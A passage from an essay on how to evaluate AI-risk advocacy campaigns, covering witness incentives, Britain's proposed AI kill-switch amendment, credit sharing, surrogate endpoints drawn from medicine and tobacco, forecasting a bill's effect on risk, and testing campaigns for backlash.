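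Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for such evaluations, contains two ideas that AI risk organisations could adopt. The first is to choose at random which finished or mature projects to evaluate. An organisation that picks its own cases will pick its successes, which would give funders a misleading picture of its record even if each investigation were honest. The second is to look for a "signature", such as campaign wording that reappears in an official document.

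Funders should also treat the protocol's final score carefully. A campaign that made a crucial contribution to a partial success gets the same score as one that made an important contribution to a complete success, and a funder choosing between them would want to know the difference.

### How far to trust a witness

Evaluators rarely have an internal note or a signature as evidence of a campaign's influence, so most evaluations depend heavily on interviews. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, ranks testimony about policy work by the witness's incentives. This makes sense under Bayes' theorem. As Befani and Mayne point out, people with a stake in a project will probably praise it whether or not it worked, so their praise is weak evidence.

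Suppose a campaign's director would claim credit for a law 95 per cent of the time if the campaign had been decisive, and 80 per cent of the time if it hadn't. With a prior of 0.30 that the campaign was decisive, the director's claim raises confidence only to 0.34. An official who fought the campaign would seldom admit that it was decisive, perhaps 20 per cent of the time if it was and 1 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Such an admission would raise confidence from 0.30 to 0.90.

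Allied groups fall in between. They have less reason than the director to exaggerate, and may compete for the same credit, but they benefit if funders believe this kind of campaign works. A lawmaker who sponsored the bill may give generous credit to the campaigners who helped, or may prefer to present the idea as her own.

A witness who opposes a campaign may still benefit from crediting it with influence. When David Sacks claimed that a billion-dollar network had manufactured public distrust of AI, he credited the network with enormous influence, but he also gave politicians a reason to disregard that distrust. Industry lobbyists also have a reason to exaggerate their opponents' power when they ask their own members for money. An evaluator should therefore ask what each witness stands to gain, whichever side the witness is on.

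Interviewing the people a campaign is trying to influence can also jeopardise the campaign, a risk that document searches don't carry. The Oxfam protocol warns of this and gives the campaign priority over the evaluation. A minister who learns that an AI group is collecting proof of its influence over her may stop meeting it. An outside evaluator who asks about the decision in general, and lets the minister bring up the group herself, would do less harm and get a more informative answer.

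### Britain's AI kill switch

NC12, the amendment that some of ControlAI's signatories backed, was a proposed new clause for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) contains the full text. The clause would have allowed regulations giving ministers power to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with the support of 11 others from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent.

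Claiming that Sobel tabled NC12 because of ControlAI is very different from claiming that Parliament adopted NC12 because of ControlAI.

The evidence on how the amendment came to be tabled is fairly good. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* states that the organisation worked with Sobel to propose it, and Computer Weekly described the proposal as Sobel's, with ControlAI's backing. ControlAI has an incentive to claim a role, but Sobel could easily have contradicted it. He instead argued for the amendment in ControlAI's newsletter, so ControlAI very likely helped.

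It is less certain that Sobel needed ControlAI to propose something like this. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records that on 2 June he called it "my amendment" and argued that Britain couldn't "pull the plug" on a dangerous AI system. When the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, he mentioned his degree in information systems. Other MPs in that debate worried about hidden kill switches in Chinese-made devices and about Britain's dependence on American cloud companies, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Given his background, Sobel might have reached the idea of a British kill switch from those concerns.

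Dated emails could show who first suggested the amendment. An evaluator could also look for distinctive phrases that the amendment shares with the campaign's earlier publications. NC12 describes systems that could "escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and if ControlAI had published that phrase earlier, it probably supplied the wording. But shared wording is stronger evidence about who wrote an amendment than about whether an MP would have tabled one anyway.

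The claim about adoption fails because Parliament didn't adopt NC12. MPs debated it on 16 June together with dozens of other proposals, but it never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, including defeats for two other new clauses. TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) covers the third, on sharing information with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial.

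When the bill reached the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that a British switch would do little against superintelligence built in the US. If they are right, NC12 would have failed at link 6 even if it had become law.

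A month later the government proposed its own AI amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment, dated 19 October, as intended to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it went much further, allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith expected Parliament to have only one real chance to scrutinise the clause, on 26 October.

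ControlAI might now claim that NC12 and the Lords amendment pushed the government into offering something milder. The claim passes a hoop test, because governments do make such concessions and the order of events fits. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. This was after NC12 but before the government publicly rejected the kill switch. Ministers may have been responding to the amendments, or to the summer's disclosures that AI models had broken into real companies' systems. The report fits both explanations, so it is straw-in-the-wind evidence.

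The content of the October amendment gives little support to the claim that ControlAI's campaign caused it. Neither Telecompaper nor Smith describes a power to shut down data centres. Amendment 6, which MPs debated alongside NC12, would have sent technical information about AI-related incidents to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The October amendment seems closer in purpose to Amendment 6 than to NC12. An evaluator who began with ControlAI's theory of change and never read the other amendments would miss Amendment 6 as a rival explanation.

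Advice from officials recommending the October amendment as a way to satisfy supporters of a kill switch would be very strong evidence that the campaign influenced the government. An evaluator could start with the minister's speeches, which are public, and then request the advice under freedom of information law, though the government can often withhold advice on policy still in development. ControlAI can fairly claim to have helped put a kill switch before Parliament. Until such evidence appears, its influence on the government's own measure is plausible but unproven.

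### The change of tone in Washington

The Trump administration's change of tone on AI risk in autumn 2026 is much harder to explain because so many people could claim credit for it. On 14 September the president called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

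The outcome itself is uncertain. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The government had also acted against a powerful model well before the president's tone changed. In the British debate in June, an MP mentioned a recent US decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Tone and policy evidently don't always move together, so an evaluator would do better to ask why one act, such as the creation of the task force, happened when it did than to try to explain "the shift".

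The table sets out five explanations for the task force. More than one may be true.

| Explanation | Trace that would help to confirm it | Public evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | Officials' papers that draw on a group's briefing | The task force's name uses the campaigners' word |
| AI company leaders and staff | Plans that follow their proposals | Leaders called for a slowdown in September |
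| Hacking incidents | Intelligence briefings about them | The intelligence director leads the task force |
| The midterm elections | Party polling or strategy memos about AI | The announcement came a month before the vote |
| Relations with China | Papers prepared for talks between the two countries | The US announced an AI dialogue with China in September |

Everything in the right-hand column is "straw-in-the-wind" evidence, which is too weak to confirm or rule out a campaign's influence. For example, advocacy groups helped to spread the word "superintelligence", but AI companies use it constantly, so the name would be quite likely even if no campaigner had influenced the White House.

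Dates are more useful because, as with the September polls, they rule out the October walkout and MIRI's film. The July letter from AI company staff and several of the hacking disclosures came before the president's "hoax" remark, so they hadn't changed his public position by mid-September. They might still have influenced officials who took weeks to persuade him. An evaluator should look most closely at the three weeks between the remark and the announcement, and find out who met the president or his advisers and what they brought.

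If campaigners did matter, their effect may have been indirect, through press coverage of the hacking incidents or by making it respectable for a company's chief executive to call for a slowdown. Each step would then need a separate test and, as with the six links, each added step makes the whole claim less likely.

The records that could show whether advocacy influenced the president are in the White House and may stay closed for years. Until they open, the available evidence is far too weak to support an organisation's claim to its donors that it changed the president's mind, or a critic's claim that advocacy played no part in the decision.

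### Sharing credit, and laws that would have come anyway

Suppose an evaluator establishes that two allied groups both contributed to a law. The law would have had a 10 per cent chance of passing with neither group, 20 per cent with either one alone, and 60 per cent with both. Taking away either group lowers the chance from 60 to 20 per cent, so each can truthfully say that it added 40 percentage points. Their claims add up to 80 points, although their joint work added only 50.

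A method from game theory called the Shapley value avoids this double counting. It averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined. Here, whichever of the two groups joins first adds 10 points and whichever joins second adds 40, so each is credited with the average, 25, and the total is 50. This split is an accounting convention and can't be used to determine which group caused the law.

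The right figure depends on the decision. A donor who is considering one group, and knows the other will go ahead regardless, should use 40 points, because that is what the donation would add. A foundation that funds both should use 50 for the pair. It should not add up the two groups' separate claims, which is an easy mistake to make when reading their annual reports one at a time.

A campaign may also have brought forward a law that would have passed later anyway. Suppose a law lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points each year it is in force, and the campaign made it pass two years earlier. The campaign then prevented 0.4 points of risk. An evaluator who assumed the law would otherwise never have passed, and counted 20 years of benefit, would credit the campaign with 4 points, ten times too much. If the evaluator is 77 per cent confident that the campaign brought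 the law forward, the expected benefit is about 0.3 points.

Bringing a law forward by two years could still matter a great deal with AI. If a company would have built a dangerous system in those two years, a law passed on the original schedule would have come too late to prevent it. The benefit therefore depends on both how much time is gained and how much danger falls within it.

An evaluator can estimate that length by looking for signs that the law was already on its way, such as similar bills, other countries' timetables and the government's own plans. In Britain, ministers were exploring new AI powers by early September. Even if ControlAI did influence the October amendment, an evaluator would still have to ask whether ministers would have introduced something similar a few months later.

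## Judging progress when the final result is years away

A campaign can bring about a law that does nothing to lower the risk. Link 6, from a law or company decision to a reduction in risk, is the hardest of the six to test. The final result is years away, and even then evaluators will learn little about any one law from it, because whether an AI catastrophe happens is a single result for the whole world.

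Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a new law has cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 from 10 per cent to 8, or that it has made no difference. If 2040 arrives without a catastrophe, her confidence that the law worked should be

(0.50 × 0.92) / (0.50 × 0.92 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.505

After fourteen years, she has moved from 50 per cent to 50.5. Evaluators therefore need a proxy they can measure sooner. Medicine has used proxies, called surrogate endpoints, for decades, and some have badly misled doctors.

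### A proxy that improved while patients died

Heart attack survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this kind of treatment also prevents deaths, which nobody knew at the time, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989).

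The researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked as judged by the proxy. They then randomly assigned 755 of them to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 (3.5 per cent) on the placebo.

Extra heartbeats were correlated with sudden death, but that didn't show that suppressing them would save anyone. A badly damaged heart might cause both, and a drug that suppresses the extra beats doesn't repair the heart. The drugs also did harm in a way the researchers couldn't identify. Doctors made a similar mistake with hormone replacement therapy. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the therapy increased heart problems.

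In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a proxy has to do before it can replace the real outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain his criteria, which for the heart drugs would be:

1. The proxy predicts the outcome. Patients with more extra beats die more often.
2. The proxy captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among patients with the same number of extra beats, those taking the drug die as often as those who aren't.
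3. A treatment that changes the proxy also changes the outcome. If the drug reduces extra beats, it reduces deaths.

The second criterion is the most demanding. It requires that

risk of death, given the extra beats and the drug = risk of death, given the extra beats alone

The extra beats met the first criterion and failed the other two.

Letters from constituents could also fail the second criterion, because online tools may have made the number of letters less informative. If a lawmaker who receives 200 one-click letters is less likely to support a bill than one who receives 200 letters that voters wrote unprompted, an advocacy group could triple the number of letters without gaining any votes.

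Correlation across individuals is therefore weak support for a proxy, especially if it comes from one trial, according to British guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor. Medical statisticians prefer to gather many trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome, then check whether the treatments that improved the proxy most also improved the outcome most. To do this for letters, an evaluator would need dozens of campaigns with known effects on both letters and votes.

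Regulators sometimes accept a proxy provisionally because patients can't wait. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs for serious conditions based on a proxy, provided the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. By 2020, companies had not completed these trials for nearly half of the uses approved this way, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* describes an earlier review of cancer drugs approved between 2008 and 2012. Two-thirds of the approvals relied on a proxy. After four and a half years on the market, 86 per cent of those had an unknown effect on survival or had failed to show any gain.

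An advocacy group that counts signatures because it has no better measure of progress should set a date for checking whether the signatories have done anything else, and decide in advance what it will change if they haven't.

### Combining several proxies

A single short-term measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several, using two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who got the treatment and their short-term measures, but not their long-term outcomes. The second comes from other people, often in the past, and records their short-term measures and long-term outcomes, but not who was treated.

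One of their examples is a school authority that wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. With invented figures, suppose records of older pupils show that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.6-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.4-point higher chance. An experiment then finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2.5. The estimated effect on graduation is

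0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4 percentage points

The weights come from past data, whereas Abramovitch and Trazzi had to choose theirs for viewer-minutes by judgement.

The method depends on three assumptions. First, the comparison in the experiment has to be fair, which random assignment ensures. Second, the test scores have to capture the whole effect of smaller classes, as Prentice's second criterion requires. If small classes also make pupils more persistent, and persistence helps them graduate, the index will miss that effect. Third, the same scores have to imply the same chance of graduating for today's pupils as for the older ones. Nobody can test the second assumption with these two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the final outcome.

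Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme that had nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to recover them using records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Data from the first year and a half gave an estimate close to the nine-year effect on employment. Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of indices that have passed such tests, so that evaluators of later programmes can reuse them.

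The index was less accurate in nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, where it underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. This was probably partly because the short-term measures missed some of the programmes' effects.

Netflix had far more data. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with the two-month results of 200 experiments, and the two agreed about 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the index's usefulness because few of the changes Netflix tested were worth launching. The two-month results supported 79 per cent of the launches that the index supported, and the index identified only 65 per cent of the changes worth launching. If the 95 per cent refers to launch decisions, about one change in ten was worth launching, so never launching anything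 would have been right about 90 per cent of the time.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but many have too few long ones to build an index from experiments alone. The experts broadly agreed that nobody can validate an index without at least some long experiments, and that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built on.

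Short-term gains may rarely become long-term losses, but Facebook found a case where they did. It weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. An advocacy group that keeps choosing the most alarming titles for its videos might see the same pattern, and a six-hour thumbnail test could not detect it.

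### Why AI policy lacks the data

An evaluator building a surrogate index for AI catastrophe would need records from many countries or periods, showing their polls, bills and laws and whether a catastrophe followed. No catastrophe of the kind these organisations fear has happened, so the records would all show the same outcome, and no statistical method could work out from them which laws reduce the risk.

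Records from nuclear power or aviation do include disasters, but it would be hard to defend treating them as comparable to data on AI. Even data from one generation of AI may not be comparable to data from the next. For example, a rule based on the computing power used to train a model becomes less useful if companies learn to build equally dangerous models with less.

An index for link 5 is more realistic. US state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year and record who sponsored each one, whether it got a hearing and whether it passed. An evaluator could use several years of these records to find out which early signs predict that a bill will become law. If bills with sponsors from only one party almost never pass, for example, a tenth sponsor from that party would be little evidence of progress.

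Once campaigners know what raises the index, however, they may make it a worse predictor. One of Sigerson and colleagues' experts described how this happens online. Users who are active a week after an experiment begins tend to be active after two months, so a company could try to raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The figure would rise, but it would no longer predict activity at two months in the same way. A campaign does much the same if it persuades one friendly Republican to add his name to a bill solely because bipartisan bills score well in the index.

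### Tobacco and the wait for deaths to fall

Tobacco campaigners waited decades for their final result, a fall in lung cancer deaths. Cigarette consumption per adult in the United States peaked in 1963, and the Surgeon General warned the following year that smoking caused lung cancer. The lung cancer death rate among American men kept rising until about 1990, because the men dying had started smoking many years earlier. An evaluator using that death rate would have judged the campaigns a failure for a quarter of a century.

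Smoking rates were a good proxy in the meantime because researchers had evidence about what happens to people who stop. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began a study of British doctors that ran for 50 years. Doctors who gave up cigarettes at 60 gained about three years of life compared with those who carried on, and those who stopped at 30 gained about ten. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, since people who quit may also look after themselves better in other ways. But it is evidence about the effect of changing the proxy, which doctors didn't have for extra heartbeats before CAST.

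A different tobacco proxy, the amount of tar measured by smoking machines, failed. Manufacturers sold "light" cigarettes that produced less tar in the machines, but people took deeper puffs and covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and the cigarettes turned out to be no safer. Anyone who had judged progress by the tar readings would have wrongly reported success.

AI risk has no equivalent of the doctors' study, because nobody has followed companies with and without a safety rule for long enough to see which cause disasters.

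### Road safety, where the last step leaves a record

Road safety campaigners learn much sooner whether their work changes outcomes, because crashes happen every day and the police record them. The US National Academies' *Objectives, Components, and Measures of Effective Traffic Safety Public Awareness and Education* (2025) describes a funnel much like links 1 to 3, with fewer people at each stage from seeing a message to driving differently. Each stage has its own source of data, from media figures and surveys to traffic cameras and finally crash reports.

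An evaluator of a campaign against speeding can check one measure against another. If drivers say in a survey that they have slowed down but roadside detectors record the same speeds as before, she knows not to trust the survey. If the recorded speeds fall but crashes don't, drivers may have slowed down only on the roads with detectors.

The National Academies warn that crashes are too rare to reveal small effects quickly, that weather and new laws also affect them, and that states count them differently. A fall from 16 crashes to 12 in one town could easily be chance, but the same 25% drop across a state with 1,600 crashes almost certainly isn't. Although crash records are available, highway authorities and others evaluate only a fraction of their campaigns.

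An evaluator could track what AI companies do, much as a road safety evaluator tracks drivers' speeds. They could ask how long a company tests a model before its own staff use it, whether outsiders can inspect its safety work, and how well it guards its models against theft. They could also track incidents in which a model breaks into a real system, which are the closest equivalent to crashes. Both are better proxies than views or signatures because they are more directly related to the danger.

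Neither has passed Prentice's test, though. Speed is a good proxy because evidence from many crashes shows how much more dangerous it is to drive fast. There is no comparable evidence on how much the risk from AI falls when testing lasts longer. Incident counts can also mislead. A law that requires companies to report incidents will probably raise the count in its first year even if it makes AI safer.

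### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, revealed a delay in training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

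The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the work that leads to stronger models doesn't stop. A group that had campaigned for a pause might still count the delay as a major success.

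Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model to help develop the next ones. This sounds weaker than the six-week delay but could achieve more, because the wait applies again each time a company finishes a model, while the six-week delay happens once. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

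The stated length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and can either overstate or understate it. A campaign that measured its success by the number of days promised would rate the six-week delay three times as high as the 14-day wait, although by these estimates the six-week delay does much less.

The two analyses agree partly because they use the same model, which nobody can check against past transitions to superintelligence. Both also measure time rather than danger. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. If the six weeks prevent a theft, they could be worth far more than three days. An outside security team could test this by trying to steal the weights under the old arrangements and the new ones.

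Companies can also obey a rule while the danger grows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought such a limit would do some good but that companies could game it. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would presumably predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit.

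### Indicators that can rise while the risk stays the same

Most organisations will keep reporting the figures they already collect. The table lists one way each common indicator can mislead and a check that would detect the problem.

| Indicator | How it can rise while risk does not fall | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Views | The same enthusiasts watch more videos | Survey a random sample of the intended audience |
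| Media mentions | Much of the coverage is hostile or copies one story | Have an outsider read and classify a random sample of articles |
| Poll agreement | The question mentions no cost or alternative | Give a random half of respondents a version that does |
| Signatures | Lawmakers sign and do nothing else | Look up their votes and questions a year later |
| Bills introduced | Sponsors propose bills that they expect to fail | Count how many get a hearing and a vote |
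| Laws passed | Companies comply without changing how they build AI | List the changes the law should force, then inspect for them |

Indicators further down the table are closer to the final result, but they change less often. A small group may get thousands of views a day but see only one relevant law passed in five years. It can use views to choose between two thumbnails, but shouldn't cite them to a funder as evidence that the world has become safer.

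### Asking forecasters what a bill would change

An organisation can also ask outsiders to estimate a bill's effect on risk. Lifland's group published its estimates for Anthropic's measures a day after the announcement, and no other method of testing link 6 is nearly as quick. The estimates would be more independent if the organisation paid a dozen forecasters who have good records, use different methods and don't know which result it wants.

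The forecasters need a more precise question than "Will AI go badly?" They could estimate the chance that an AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2032, as judged by a named panel, once assuming the bill passes and once assuming it fails.

The obvious way to use the answers is to subtract one from the other, which can make a good bill look dangerous. Suppose next year is equally likely to be alarming or calm. In an alarming year, the bill has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and it cuts the risk of a disaster from 10 per cent to 8. In a calm year, it has a 20 per cent chance of passing and cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1.6. The bill therefore lowers the risk by a fifth in either kind of year. But a forecaster who answers the two questions correctly will say

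risk if the bill passes = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1.6 ≈ 6.7 per cent

risk if the bill fails = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent

The bill seems to nearly double the risk, because legislators are more likely to pass it when the world is already dangerous. To remove this bias, the organisation can ask forecasters to imagine that the final vote is tied and a coin toss decides it. Conditions at the time of the vote are then the same whether the bill passes or fails, so the difference between the two risk forecasts is the estimated effect of the bill.

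Forecasters also start from very different estimates of the risk. If two forecasters both think a bill would cut the risk by a fifth, the one who started at 5 per cent will report a fall of one percentage point, and the one who started at 50 per cent will report a fall of ten. The organisation should ask for the proportional reduction as well, to tell whether forecasters disagree about the bill or only about how dangerous AI is.

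Some forecasters may give any AI bill credit for sounding responsible. The organisation can test for this by adding a decoy bill that merely renames an advisory committee, just as a survey uses the invented film to detect false recall. If forecasters think the decoy cuts the risk by 3 per cent and the real bill cuts it by 4 per cent, they see little value in the real bill beyond its sounding responsible.

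Nobody can score the most important forecasts in time for them to be useful. The organisation should therefore add questions with earlier answers, such as whether the three largest AI companies will let outside testers examine a new model within six months of the bill passing. A common way to score the answers is

score = (forecast probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave a 70 per cent chance to an event that happened scores 0.09, someone who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64, and lower is better. Over many questions, the scores show whose judgement to trust about the near future. Whether the same people are any good at predicting catastrophes is unknown, since accuracy over six months is itself only a proxy for accuracy over ten years.

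Forecasts are therefore better for comparing policies than for claiming a particular reduction in risk. If a dozen forecasters with different methods all think that a waiting period would reduce risk more than a one-off delay, a campaign has a decent reason to ask for one. But it shouldn't claim in its annual report that its last law cut the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, even if that is the forecasters' estimate.

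### If transformative AI arrives first

Many campaigners expect AI to transform society within a few years, at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If they are right, nobody will have time to build up a set of tested proxies or to follow companies for decades, as Doll and Hill followed doctors.

Even if superintelligence were only two years away, advocacy organisations would still have time to test most of the steps between awareness work and its final result. A film experiment with a follow-up survey takes about two months, and a comparison of lawmakers briefed now with those briefed later takes about six. The results would arrive in time to change what a campaign does next.

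Dates matter more when time is short, since a weak law that applies from next month may prevent more than a strict one that comes too late. For every law or promise it wins, an organisation should record the first day a company must behave differently, and then check whether it does. Anthropic's delay was supposed to last until January 2027, so someone with access to the company could confirm when pretraining began. They could also check whether the company waits 14 days before using each new model for research.

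Organisations can also look for loopholes before a bill passes by paying a few engineers who have worked at AI companies to design a dangerous system that complies with every clause of the draft. If the engineers find a way within a week, a company with thousands of staff will find one too, and the campaign can still ask for a better bill. Failing to find a loophole wouldn't prove that the law will lower the risk, but the exercise costs little and organisations can learn from it without waiting for a catastrophe.

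## Testing for backlash and other harm

Awareness work can make a problem worse, and an organisation that measures only the changes it hopes for won't notice. The US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, whose evaluation Hornik led, may have worsened the problem it was meant to reduce. GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that Congress gave the campaign over $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004. The White House drug policy office, which ran the campaign, expected young people's attitudes to change within one to two years and their drug use within two to three.

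The evaluation contracts alone cost $42.7 million. The advertisements ran nationwide, so the researchers couldn't choose at random who saw them, and they had no measurements from before the campaign began. Instead, they interviewed a national sample of 9- to 18-year-olds up to four times between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 people. Hornik and Jacobsohn explain in *The Best Laid Plans* (2009) that participants heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a laptop. They answered questions about marijuana first, then saw or heard recent advertisements and said how often they had come across them. The researchers compared similar young people who had seen different amounts of advertising, and checked whether exposure in one round predicted attitudes and drug use in the next.

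More than 94 per cent of the young people reported seeing or hearing anti-drug advertisements every month, typically two or three a week. Those who saw more were no more opposed to marijuana than those who saw fewer, and by the next round they were slightly less opposed. Among those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3 per cent definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4 per cent of those who had seen twelve or more. Among girls and among children aged about 13, those who saw more advertisements were more likely to start using marijuana.

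One possible explanation is that the advertisements made drug use seem common. An advertisement that teaches a 13-year-old how to refuse marijuana also implies that somebody will offer it. In the surveys, young people who saw more of the campaign became more likely to think that others their age used marijuana.

Hornik and Jacobsohn call the evidence of harm tentative. Teenagers who were already becoming curious about drugs may have remembered the advertisements better, although the researchers adjusted for earlier attitudes and many other differences. The drug policy office objected that the study was poorly suited to measuring impact and that the campaign had since changed. GAO reviewed the methods and found the results credible.

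Several national surveys showed marijuana use falling from 2002. When it became clear that the evaluation wouldn't show a benefit, the drug policy office offered Congress those surveys as evidence that the campaign had worked, according to an official quoted by Youth Today. Without the evaluation, Congress would have had little reason to doubt that claim.

### Writing down the harms in advance

Suppose an evaluator tests ten films. Five raise support for regulation by two percentage points and five lower it by two, so the average effect is zero. If she is looking only for gains, she will record the five losses as "no effect", and her average becomes

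(5 × 2 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 1 percentage point

Testing more films or more people won't remove this bias. She has to count losses as losses.

An organisation should therefore pre-register possible harms alongside benefits. For each harm, it should state how and in whom it will measure it, how large an effect would matter, and what it will do if it finds one. For example, it might commit to withdrawing a film unless the results rule out a fall of more than five percentage points in the share of viewers who call deepfakes a serious problem.

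The organisation needs to rule out harm rather than merely fail to find it, because a small study will rarely find a statistically significant harm even if there is one. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a film that did serious damage could easily pass. If the film does no harm, the organisation needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a five-point fall. It should also ask a critic of the campaign to help draw up the list of possible harms, since its own staff are unlikely to think of everything that could go wrong.

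### Distraction from present harms

Many critics of AI risk advocacy argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and deepfake pornography. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about existential risk reduces concern about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, on either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of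 a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

In the second experiment, however, there was a warning sign: people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after an adjustment for testing many hypotheses. This adjustment guards against false alarms, but when the outcome is a harm, it also makes a campaign look safer. Hoes and Gilardi sensibly measured the same outcome again in their third experiment, with 4,800 people, and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. That result rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

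These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey participant can rate every danger highly, while a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that effects on funding and regulators' attention remain open questions.

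For the public, an organisation could add present AI harms to the list of national problems among which people divide 100 points. For lawmakers, ControlAI could use the experiment that invites them to briefings in random order, and count not only their questions about superintelligence but also those about deepfakes, discrimination and fraud. If the lawmakers invited first asked fewer questions about these last three topics than lawmakers still waiting, the briefings would be displacing other work on AI.

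### Partisan polarisation

If voters come to see AI risk as one party's cause, politicians in the other party gain a reason to oppose any action on it. A campaign could then increase average concern and still make legislation less likely.

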